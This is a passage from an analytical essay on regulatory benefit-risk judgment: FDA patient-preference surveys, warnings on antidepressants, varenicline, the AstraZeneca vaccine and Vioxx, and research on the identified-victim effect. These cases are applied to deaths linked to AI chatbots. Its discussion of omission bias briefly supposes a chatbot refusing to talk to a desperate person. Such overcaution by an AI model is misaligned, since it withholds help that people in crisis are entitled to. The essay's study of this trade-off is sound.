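In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) ran a discrete-choice experiment on weight-loss devices with 540 American adults whose body mass index (BMI) was at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. They used the resulting preference weights to build a tool that estimates either the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss, or the smallest weight loss that would justify a device's risks. In their example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a device with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death if it reduced total body weight by about 10% for five years.

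In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to reduce hunger. It was the first obesity device the agency had approved since 2007, even though it had failed its main trial. Surgeons implanted it in 233 people but left it switched off in 76 of them as a control group. After a year, the active group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight (weight above a BMI of 25) and the control group 15.9%, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*. The trial was meant to show a difference of at least ten percentage points, but the difference was 8.5. Serious harms related to the device, its implantation or the therapy affected 3.7% of the active group, and nobody died.

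An advisory panel still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA also considered the willing minority identified in the survey. Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity* (2015) reported the survey's finding that "a group of patients would accept risks" of this kind for the expected weight loss. The ten-point margin reflected the designers' view of a worthwhile benefit, and asking patients is a reasonable way to check that view.

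RTI International, whose researchers ran the survey with the FDA, announced that the survey had contributed to the decision. But RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* acknowledges that nobody can say how much weight the FDA gave it.

It isn't obvious from the published numbers that the survey favours the device. At the trial's average BMI of 40.9, excess weight is about 39% of total weight. Patients in the active group therefore lost roughly 9.5% of their body weight, close to the 10% in Ho and colleagues' example. But the control group lost about 6.2%, so the pulses added only about 3.3 percentage points, a third of what the risk-tolerant patient wanted. By 18 months the gap had grown to about 5% of body weight, but the researchers had data for only 55% of the control group.

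This comparison may be unfair to Maestro, because its risk of death could be well below 1 in 10,000, but the trial was too small to show that. None of the 233 people who had the operation died, which is still consistent with a risk as high as about 1 in 80. The FDA required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five years after approval. That should show whether the weight loss lasts, but 100 patients are far too few to detect a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Regulators can use a survey to learn what risk patients would accept, but someone still has to measure the device's actual risk.

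The FDA has since widened the role of such surveys to cover a device's whole life, from early design to enforcement after it goes on sale, in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, which replaced the 2016 guidance in March 2026. In one case that Hogan Lovells describes, a company surveyed 142 patients about having dialysis at home with no caregiver present. Enough of them said they would accept the added danger for the FDA to extend the device's approved use. Hogan Lovells still considers the FDA's record of relying on preference studies limited. Companies also choose whether to submit a study, so a company that finds its patients are cautious may not submit it.

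### Stated choices and real ones

Participants in a discrete-choice experiment make only hypothetical choices. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death on a questionnaire may back out at the hospital, and someone who refuses it may feel differently after another year of illness. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research*, from an expert group that the World Health Organization helped to convene, describes the usefulness of stated-preference studies as "still not well established".

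Survey respondents may see risks of 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10,000 as equally "tiny". The FDA wants people who fill in a survey by themselves to take a tutorial and a quiz first, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026). Even respondents who understand the number well enough to pass the quiz might not act on it.

Real choices can be hard to interpret too. Between 12 and 18 months after surgery, 12 patients in Maestro's active group decided to have the device removed, but so did seven in the much smaller control group. The active group's removals are therefore not clear evidence of regret.

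### People in crisis and children

Some of the people most at risk from an assistant are poorly placed to answer such a survey. The formula for maximum acceptable risk divides by the weight a respondent gives to the risk. A suicidal person may hardly see death as a harm, so that weight approaches zero and the "acceptable" risk grows without limit. Regulators should not treat that result as permission. Researchers could instead ask people who have survived a crisis what protection they would want in another one, though this would leave out those who died.

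When a device is for children, the FDA may consider parents' preferences. A company that had developed a way to fit ear tubes in a doctor's office surveyed parents to help design its trial. Consulting families can also lead to more protection. After patients and parents discussed the safety of children's insulin pumps with the FDA, the agency worked with a company on a lockout feature to prevent unintended doses, according to FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making*. Unlike with an insulin pump, though, parents may not know that their child confides in a chatbot.

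### Patients who would refuse

Suppose 70 out of 100 patients would accept a risk of death of up to 8 in 10,000 for some benefit, and the other 30 would accept only up to 1 in 10,000. The average limit is 5.9 in 10,000, so a device with a risk of 5 in 10,000 would pass a test based on the average, even though 30 patients would refuse it.

This does little harm with an implant, because those 30 can decline the operation. Likewise, dialysis patients who don't want to be alone can keep their caregiver. Approval gives patients an option, so a regulator can reasonably grant it because one group is willing to accept the risks. Regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* said they would be prepared to approve a product if a study showed that a subpopulation would tolerate its risks.

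This argument is weaker for a general-purpose assistant. An informed adult can decline to use one, but a developer that loosens a safeguard may loosen it for everyone, including people who would have refused the trade and people who don't know they are in danger. Letting informed adults choose looser settings would be closer to the dialysis case, provided the developer could tell who was an adult and who was in crisis.

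Even that wouldn't protect people harmed by somebody else's use. If ChatGPT contributed to the killing in Maine, the woman who died hadn't accepted a risk in exchange for a benefit. How much her lack of consent should count is a moral question, and users who answer a survey can't consent for her.

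## What happened when medical regulators acted on reports of deaths?

Benefit-risk methods work best when a regulator already has good trial data. Regulators usually learn of unexpected deaths from less reliable evidence called *adverse event reports*, which describe harm that followed use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. For example, a patient starts a pill and dies a week later, and a doctor, a relative or the manufacturer tells the regulator. Officials must then decide whether to act at once or wait for better evidence, and people can be harmed either way. They have made this choice for antidepressants, a drug for quitting smoking, a Covid-19 vaccine and a painkiller, and later evidence has supported some of their decisions much more than others.

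### Antidepressants and young people

Concern about antidepressants came from trials as well as individual stories. In May 2003 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, advised doctors against giving paroxetine to anyone under 18, partly because young people taking it in trials had shown more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The FDA issued its own advisory days later. Drug companies had recorded such events inconsistently, and most of those in one paroxetine trial appeared under "emotional lability". The FDA therefore had suicide experts at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

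*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that across 23 trials in young people, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo, with a 95% interval of 1.14 to 2.77. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, and most of the events were thoughts, not attempts. Spielmans and colleagues argue that most trials excluded young people who were actively suicidal and that staff saw the participants very regularly, so the absence of deaths may not apply to ordinary patients.

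The largest publicly funded trial, of 439 depressed adolescents, gives a better idea of absolute risk. In its first 12 weeks, 9.2% of those on fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event, against 2.7% on placebo, or one extra event for about every 15 patients treated. A later paper on the trial reported 12 placebo patients with events instead of three, but nine of the 12 were taking an antidepressant by the time of the event. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, only because the researchers had counted patients by the treatment they were first assigned.

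In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants, covering children and adolescents. It extended the warning to adults under 25 in 2007. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported that the agency also took the unusual step of adding that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

Prescribing fell sharply after the warnings. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied insurance records from 11 American health plans. They used interrupted time series analysis, extending the trends from before the warnings and comparing them with what happened afterwards. Insurance records capture suicide attempts poorly, so they counted poisonings by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers, as a stand-in. The table shows the changes in the second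 year after the warnings.

| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings by psychotropic drugs | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Down 31.0% (0.70 percentage points) | Up 21.7% (2 per 100,000 people) | No change |
| 18–29 | Down 24.3% (1.22 points) | Up 33.7% (4 per 100,000) | No change |
| 30–64 | Down 14.5% (1.62 points) | Up 5.2%, not statistically significant | No change |

That amounts to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. Lu and colleagues blame the news coverage as well as the warnings, citing headlines such as "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". If they are right, frightened families and doctors avoided a treatment that would have prevented some suicide attempts.

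Critics have focused on the use of poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cited a validation study in which about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but Spielmans and colleagues point out that this was the Canadian figure and the American one was 67%. The measure also misses most attempts. Two researchers from the validation study co-wrote a published reply to Lu and colleagues that cited five other data sources showing no rise in attempts or deaths.

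A poor measure can still show a sudden change if it is equally poor before and after. But when Lu and colleagues instead counted poisonings by any drug, the rise among adolescents shrank to 13.9% and the rise among young adults disappeared.

The size of the effect is also a problem. Only about 700 fewer adolescents in every 100,000 were getting antidepressants in a given quarter, so if they accounted for the two extra poisonings, missing treatment must have raised their risk by about 1 in 350. That increase is roughly 30 times the average adolescent's total risk of such a poisoning. The explanation isn't impossible, because depressed teenagers are in far more danger than average, and the warnings may have kept others from seeing a doctor at all. But antidepressant use fell by the most percentage points among adults aged 30 to 64, who had no clear rise in poisonings. Unless the adults who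 went without were mostly mild cases, that makes it hard to believe that losing antidepressants caused the rise among the young.

The claim that the warnings increased deaths began with a 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues. They noted a 14% rise in American youth suicide between 2003 and 2004, although the FDA didn't order the boxed warning until October 2004. They also forecast 44 more deaths among under-15s in 2005 than in 2003, but Spielmans and colleagues report that this increase didn't happen.

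Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, make a stronger case. They found 34 studies and kept the 11 with designs that reduce bias. Several of these showed that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and the reviewers conclude that poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored their patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warnings, and it found no evidence that they did. The review isn't wholly independent of the earlier work, since Soumerai and Lu coauthored both. Soumerai also led an analysis of suicide deaths up to 2017, described by Psychiatric News, but much besides the drug label changed for young Americans over those years. Spielmans and colleagues note that youth suicides have more recently risen alongside prescriptions,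 which is hard to reconcile with blaming the deaths on a lack of antidepressants.

The evidence that the drugs can make some young people suicidal comes from randomised trials. The evidence that the warning led to deaths is much weaker, because it comes from comparing time periods. Both claims could still be true. A drug might endanger a few patients in their first weeks and protect many more over the following years, in which case an accurate warning could lead to deaths by driving away people who would have benefited. The fall in care is well established, and although the deaths are not, a regulator can't assume that a warning does no harm.

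The FDA has kept the warning. Asked about the 2024 review, a spokesperson told MDedge that the agency generally doesn't comment on specific studies. A Duke Health patient information page, current to April 2026, describes suicidal thoughts as a risk of the drugs but adds that the FDA recognises the benefits may be greater for many young people. In Britain, MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026) announced new measures in October to make the risk clearer to patients of all ages. That month the psychiatrists George Dawson and Ronald Pies, in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (2026), concluded that the drugs protect adults overall and don't increase completed suicide among the young. They also corrected the US health secretary, who had told Congress that the boxed warning covers "suicidal, homicidal behavior".

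Supporters of the drugs also tell stories, which are no better as evidence than a list of deaths. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that parents had hugged her on the street and said, "I feel like I have my child back."

### Varenicline and the people who didn't quit

The FDA approved varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006. Davies and Thomas (2016) recount in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* that newspapers and websites soon carried stories of people who had become suicidal while taking the drug, and that doctors and patients sent similar reports to the FDA. The agency issued its first alert in November 2007 and required a boxed warning in July 2009.

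These reports were hard to interpret because they had no comparison group. Giving up nicotine can make people anxious and low, whatever method they use. According to *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients*, nearly half of the people in the reports had a psychiatric history and 42% were taking psychotropic drugs. Some of them would probably have become suicidal even without the pill. Publicity may also have brought in more reports, since a doctor who has read an FDA alert is more likely to connect a patient's despair with the pill.

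To find out whether varenicline was responsible, researchers needed to compare people taking it with similar smokers who were trying to quit without it. The EAGLES trial enrolled 8,144 smokers, with and without psychiatric disorders, and randomly assigned them to varenicline, another drug (bupropion), nicotine patches or a placebo. *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES* describes 12 weeks of treatment and 12 of follow-up at 140 centres in 16 countries. The researchers combined 16 kinds of psychiatric harm into a single outcome because each was too rare to compare reliably alone.

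*Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that researchers found no significant increase in psychiatric harm on varenicline in smokers with or without psychiatric disorders, and that varenicline helped more people quit than any of the other treatments. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, nine years after its first alert.

Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* that a trial can find "no significant increase" either because the drug is harmless or because the data aren't sensitive enough to show the harm. With about 2,000 people in each group, EAGLES was too small to exclude a slight rise in suicide itself. Participants with psychiatric disorders also had to be stable when they joined, so the trial provides little evidence about people in an acute crisis. Still, its results make it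 hard to believe that varenicline often caused the kind of breakdown described in the reports.

Meanwhile, American prescriptions for the drug fell by 76%, from about 2 million in the last quarter of 2007 to 531,000 in the first quarter of 2014, according to *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients*. The paper also cites an estimate by Gaballa and colleagues that this led to 17,000 avoidable deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. The prescriptions were counted, but the number of deaths depends on how many of the smokers who missed out on the drug would have quit for good, how many quit by other means, and how much of the fall was due to the FDA. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, 1,700 people a year would have died because of the warning, and no one could identify which people they were.

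The reports were a good reason to run a trial, but EAGLES didn't start until November 2011, four years after the first alert, and its results came out only in 2016. That year, Davies and Thomas argued that patients and doctors would take the boxed warning to mean that varenicline caused the harm, and that this misrepresented the evidence.

In January 2026, the FDA reached a similar conclusion about some newer weight-loss drugs and asked manufacturers to remove suicide warnings from Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. According to epocrates' *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (2026), officials had reviewed 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims and found no increased risk. WTOP's *Popular weight-loss drugs shouldn’t carry suicide warnings, FDA says* (2026) adds that two years earlier the agency had found no link but couldn't rule out a small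 one.

### Clots after a Covid-19 vaccine

On 15 March 2021, several European countries suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots and some suspicious deaths. *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events* reports that three days later the UK regulator (MHRA) said the evidence didn't suggest that the vaccine caused the clots, while the EU regulator (EMA) thought a causal link possible and added a warning to the leaflet. The EMA's safety committee still supported resuming the vaccine's use.

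Doctors had seen an unusual clot in the veins that drain the brain. Between 11 February and 4 April, European and British authorities gave 34 million vaccine doses and received 169 reports of this clot, or five per million doses. *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* concludes that this was well above the expected number. It gives a normal rate of 15 cases per million people a year, which would mean at most about 73 cases among 34 million people in those 52 days, and fewer if we count only the days after each person's injection. The article also calculates that five cases per million would be expected over four months. Comparing the reports with that figure makes the vaccine look harmless because four months is more than twice as long as the period the reports covered.

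Counting all clots together could obscure an increase in this rare type. In the Italian region of Lombardy, vaccinated people had 1.8 clots in the veins per 10,000 person-months (a person-month is one person followed for a month), and unvaccinated people had 2.7. For clots in the brain's veins alone, *Balancing Benefits and Harms of COVID-19 Vaccines* gives rates of 0.02 for vaccinated people and 0.01 for unvaccinated people. An analyst who looked only at the total might have concluded that the vaccine prevented clots.

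Once regulators accepted that the risk might be real, they had to compare it with the deaths that the vaccine prevented. A simple version of the comparison is:

Deaths prevented = people vaccinated × chance of catching Covid-19 without the vaccine × chance of dying from it × vaccine's effectiveness against death

Deaths caused = people vaccinated × chance of a clot due to the vaccine × chance of dying from the clot

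The vaccine's benefits and its clot risk both depended on age, since Covid-19 is far more dangerous for older people and the clots were more common in younger ones. Only the benefits depended on the infection rate. The EMA's safety committee therefore compared the benefits with the clot risk for each age group at high, medium and low infection rates.

In later national studies, the balance of benefits and risks varied widely. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* modelled use of the vaccine in France from May to September 2021. In the model, vaccinating people aged 55 and over prevented 355 Covid-19 deaths in that age group and caused three deaths from clots. Covid-19 would have had to become more than 100 times rarer for the risks to outweigh the benefits. But vaccinating all adults prevented only four Covid-19 deaths among people aged 18 to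 29, and the risks outweighed the benefits in the youngest groups.

*A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* estimated that, among Italians in their twenties, the vaccine prevented 0.70 Covid-19 deaths for each death it caused. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.27 to 2.11, so the vaccine could have caused more deaths than it prevented, or fewer. If Covid-19 deaths in that age group had been about 43% more common, the central estimate would have been one death prevented for each death caused. In most other groups under 60, the benefits were much larger than the risks.

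A suspension for all ages therefore did older people more harm than good unless it was very short, though it may have benefited the young. On 7 April Britain advised offering people under 30 a different vaccine if one was available. That condition mattered because they lost very little by avoiding AstraZeneca's vaccine if they could get another the same week, but would go months without protection if they had to wait until summer.

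Even an age restriction can harm people. In the French model, limiting the vaccine to people aged 55 and over led to 42,400 hospital admissions for Covid-19 by September, compared with 38,100 with no age limit, partly because younger adults took longer to get vaccinated. The extra patients can't be individually identified, whereas a doctor can often identify a young person with a vaccine-related clot. A young adult deciding whether to have the injection might reasonably care most about their own risk, but a health minister also has to consider the 4,300 extra admissions.

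### The heart attacks nobody thought to report

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), Merck's painkiller for arthritis and other conditions. It was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In Merck's VIGOR trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, serious stomach and bowel damage was about half as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older drug, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

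The same trial also gave the first clear warning that rofecoxib might harm the heart. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that about 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% on naproxen. With roughly 4,000 patients in each group, that is about 20 heart attacks against four. The trial had no placebo group, and its researchers suggested that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, but the trial alone couldn't show how much of the difference came from each drug.

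Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA in June 2000. Outside scientists urged the agency to demand a trial designed to test rofecoxib's effect on the heart, but the FDA settled for precautions on the label. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that critics found these precautions inadequate. In September 2004, results came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Unlike VIGOR, APPROVe had a placebo group, and patients on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks as those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

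By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, published in 2026, gives APPROVe's result as 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients and suggests this could mean 1.3 million worldwide. That is almost certainly too high, because trial patients took the drug daily for a long time, and the estimate applies their risk to everyone who took it, including people who used it for two weeks. But even 5% of that figure would be 65,000 people.

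Rofecoxib could cause so many heart attacks unnoticed because heart attacks are common. Among a doctor's 50 older patients, one might have a heart attack within two years without the drug. If rofecoxib doubles the risk, the doctor sees two, and neither looks strange enough to report because both patients are elderly and perhaps overweight. Three cases of a brain infection were enough to halt sales of natalizumab because almost nobody gets that infection otherwise. Regulators who wait for striking cases will tend to catch rare harms and miss increases in common ones. *Early Identification* also cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

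Researchers can avoid this problem by using health records. In a *nested case-control study*, they take everyone in a database who had a heart attack, match them with similar people who didn't, and check whether more of the first group had been taking the drug. This works even if nobody suspected the drug at the time, but it requires records of who took what and what happened to them. No such database routinely links people's use of AI assistants to their later health.

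The company with the best data on a drug may also have the least interest in finding its harms. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a published paper on another of Merck's rofecoxib trials left out some participants' deaths. The trial paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft of the paper, and that he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

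## Do people give more weight to identified victims?

In 1968 Thomas Schelling asked readers to imagine a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". But he expected few people to grieve or donate if Massachusetts went without a sales tax and its hospitals deteriorated, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths.

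If Schelling was right, alarm about a handful of deaths linked to ChatGPT might reflect bias more than danger. That argument assumes that people give identified victims more weight and that officials do the same when they regulate. The evidence for the first assumption has weakened a lot since about 2016, and there was never much evidence for the second.

The usual real-life example is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. Her case doesn't show that identified children usually attract a lot of money, because nobody keeps a list of the ones whose appeals raised almost nothing.

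### Four differences between the girl and the statistic

Schelling's girl differs from a statistical victim in several ways at once. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four of these differences, using a pair of scenarios for each. The table shows how 86 people, mostly students, rated the importance of acting in each scenario. People not counted in a row rated its two scenarios equally.

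| Difference | Scenarios | Rated the first higher | Rated the second higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured secretary on her way to see her parents, or an injured "person" | 8 | 13 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt that will kill exactly ten people, or yogurt that will kill about ten | 26 | 6 |
| Share of those at risk | Saving all 25 people who die each year at one road interchange, or 25 of the 50,000 who die on all roads | 44 | 13 |
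| Timing | Finding someone already exposed to a pesticide, or someone about to be | 12 | 24 |

Only the third difference, a preference for saving a large share of those at risk, held up. It persisted when another 41 people compared the scenarios side by side, and narrowly missed statistical significance in a second study of visitors to Pittsburgh airport. The preference for preventing certain deaths faded in the side-by-side comparison and didn't appear at the airport. Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that an identified victim moves us because she is a group of one, so the whole group will die without help.

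Musk and Altman were, in effect, arguing about which group to compare the deaths against. The same nine deaths affect every family in a group of nine grieving families, but are a tiny fraction of almost a billion users. Jenni and Loewenstein warned that the choice of group is often arbitrary, and advised against letting the group's size influence policy in most cases.

### Experiments that found an effect

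Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that the size of the group was the whole explanation, so they tested whether identifying a victim matters even without any personal details. Seventy-six students played a game in which everyone received $10 and half then lost it. Those who kept their money could share it with a loser known only by a number. Donors who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

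In a later experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh each received $5 and a letter asking for money to house a poor family. People gave $2.93 on average if the letter said that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 if it said that the charity would choose later. Neither group learned which family it was.

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked 247 Israeli students how much they would give towards a drug costing about $300,000, which would save either one sick child or eight. Students offered an average of 84 shekels for one child when they saw the child's name, age and photograph, and 47 when the child was unidentified. The same details made almost no difference for the eight children (43 shekels against 44). In a later experiment with real money, students gave about twice as much to save one identified child as to save eight, although the total amount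 needed was the same. If this pattern applied to chatbots, a lawsuit over one teenager would move people more than a list of nine victims.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to correct the bias toward identified victims. They paid people $5 for an unrelated survey and then asked them to give to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Others first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. After the lesson, those who read about Rokia gave only $1.36, and those who read the statistics gave $1.26, hardly more than without the lesson. In another experiment, printing the statistics next to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

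So people became more consistent by caring less about Rokia. An official who learns about the bias might likewise discount a named death without taking unnamed ones any more seriously. Small and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the inconsistency alone whether people give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones. Their results do suggest that a regulator's effects table would weaken any pull of the individual story, because it puts a death next to the figures for everyone else.

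### Larger studies find almost nothing

Most of these experiments had only about 30 to 50 people in each group, and small studies can easily produce large differences by chance. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims, or when an appeal had features such as a photograph of a child in poverty. The three largest studies, one of which had 12,802 participants, found almost no effect.

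Even .05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for this publication bias. The correlation fell to .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the method can shrink estimates of real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect.

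That objection to the reanalysis is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to new experiments. Maier and colleagues ran their own version of the Rokia experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* and found no evidence that identification mattered. At the upper end of their interval, it would explain 0.3% of the variation in giving.

Kogut and Ritov's second study had 112 participants. Another team repeated it with 2,003 Americans, kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set beforehand, and published the results in 2024. People offered about $3 of a hypothetical $5 whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and photographs. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since about 36% of people in one condition offered all of it. But people's ratings of their distress and sympathy showed no effect of identification either. The experiment could detect other differences,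 since people offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

These results show that a name and a photograph don't reliably make people much more generous. They could still have a modest effect in particular cases, and neither replication used Small and Loewenstein's design.

We also can't infer from the original experiments or the failed replications whether stories about identified victims sway regulators. A donor in these experiments gives up a few dollars to help someone who can still be saved, usually after reading a paragraph. An official decides what other people may use, often after someone has died, and has staff to look up the figures. News coverage of a death linked to a chatbot may also include the last messages and an interview with the parents, far more detail than any of these experiments gave.

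### Other reasons to overreact to a vivid death

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that this habit can reinforce itself. Each time people repeat an alarming claim, it seems more plausible to others, and some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous. The claim about nine ChatGPT deaths, which grew stronger as it spread, had some of these features.

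In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, but the experts didn't consider either a high concern. Availability leads people to misjudge probability, so better data should correct it, at least partly, but a preference for identified victims could persist even among people who knew the exact risk. Availability can also lead to too little concern, as with Vioxx, when nobody pictured a painkiller causing an ordinary heart attack.

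*Neglect of scale* means responding to a problem in about the same way whether it affects a few people or many. This part of Kogut and Ritov's results replicated better than the rest. Their students offered about as much for one unidentified child as for eight, and so did the Americans in the replication. Someone who neglects scale might be as alarmed by 10 deaths as by 1,000. But they might also be no more impressed by a benefit to 100 million people than by the same benefit to one million, so it isn't obvious which way this distorts the comparison between benefits and deaths.

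*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron found that people hesitated to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to do so. Jenni and Loewenstein note that people hesitated more if the deaths would all fall within a small "risk group", even though nobody could tell beforehand who belonged to it. People seem to have been reacting to victims who were still statistical and only appeared more concentrated.

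Omission bias has replicated better than the identified-victim effect. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (2020), repeated a classic experiment with 313 people and again found that people judged harmful actions to be more immoral than harmful omissions. A developer with the same bias would worry more about a chatbot that says something dangerous than about one that refuses to talk to a desperate person, even if both led to the same number of deaths. Whether this is a bias is partly an ethical question, since many people think that killing is worse than letting die.

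### Who gets the blame

An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect to see its victims on the news. If the same official delays a good one, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families may never hear of the drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

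In one part of Jenni and Loewenstein's airport study, participants imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. In one version, they refused to fund an expensive treatment that had a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning, and the child died. In the other, they refused to fund a screening programme when there was a 0.1% chance that any local child would be exposed to fatal levels of lead, and a child later died. Participants said they would feel more responsible in the first case. This was the paper's clearest identified-victim effect, though it concerned responsibility rather than generosity. But the two versions differed in all four ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered, and the participants weren't hospital administrators.

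The imbalance in blame isn't fixed, because victims of delay can sometimes make themselves known. In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Patients can organise like this when they have a diagnosis and know about a drug. People who might have benefited from a more helpful chatbot would find it much harder, since most will never know what they missed.

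People may also judge the company more harshly because it has a name. Small and colleagues report that a 2005 study by Small and Loewenstein found that people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones and punished them more. On that evidence, naming OpenAI might affect people's judgments at least as much as naming the victim. But that experiment was also about individuals, and people may react differently to a corporation.

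### When a machine does the harm

Most studies of how people blame machines have used self-driving cars or imaginary robots. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The researchers therefore worried that the public would react too little to faulty automation and that juries would be too lenient with carmakers.

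Deaths linked to chatbots nearly always involve human decisions too, so people might similarly blame the chatbot too little. The comparison is loose, because a suicidal teenager has no duty to supervise a chatbot as a driver has to watch the road, and it would be cruel to describe his death as his own error.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 4,566 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021) and found that many wanted self-driving cars to meet extremely high safety standards before they would use one. One reason was that people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are an unusually safe driver would see a car that is merely safer than the average driver as less safe than driving themselves. People may similarly feel sure that a chatbot could never talk them into anything, in which case they would ask for too little protection.

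People may also show less omission bias when they judge machines. Malle and colleagues, in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), described a runaway mining train that would kill several people unless someone diverted it towards one person. Participants expected a robot to divert the train more than they expected a human to, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. If people judge assistants the same way, a company could still be blamed when its chatbot refuses to help. But the effect of a conversation with someone in crisis is much less predictable than the effect of diverting a train.

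### What regulators have actually done

The closest evidence on professionals comes from doctors. Kogut and Ritov describe a 1990 finding by Redelmeier and Tversky that physicians were more likely to order an extra test or spend time assessing a patient when considering one patient than when considering a group. But a doctor's job is to look after the patient in front of them, so the finding may not apply to regulators, who have to look after all patients.

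The best-known study of bias in a safety regulator, *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999), examined the EPA's decisions about how thoroughly to clean up 130 of America's worst hazardous waste sites under the Superfund programme. The risk level officials aimed for depended largely on local politics and biased perceptions of risk. Their choices were consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an initial figure.

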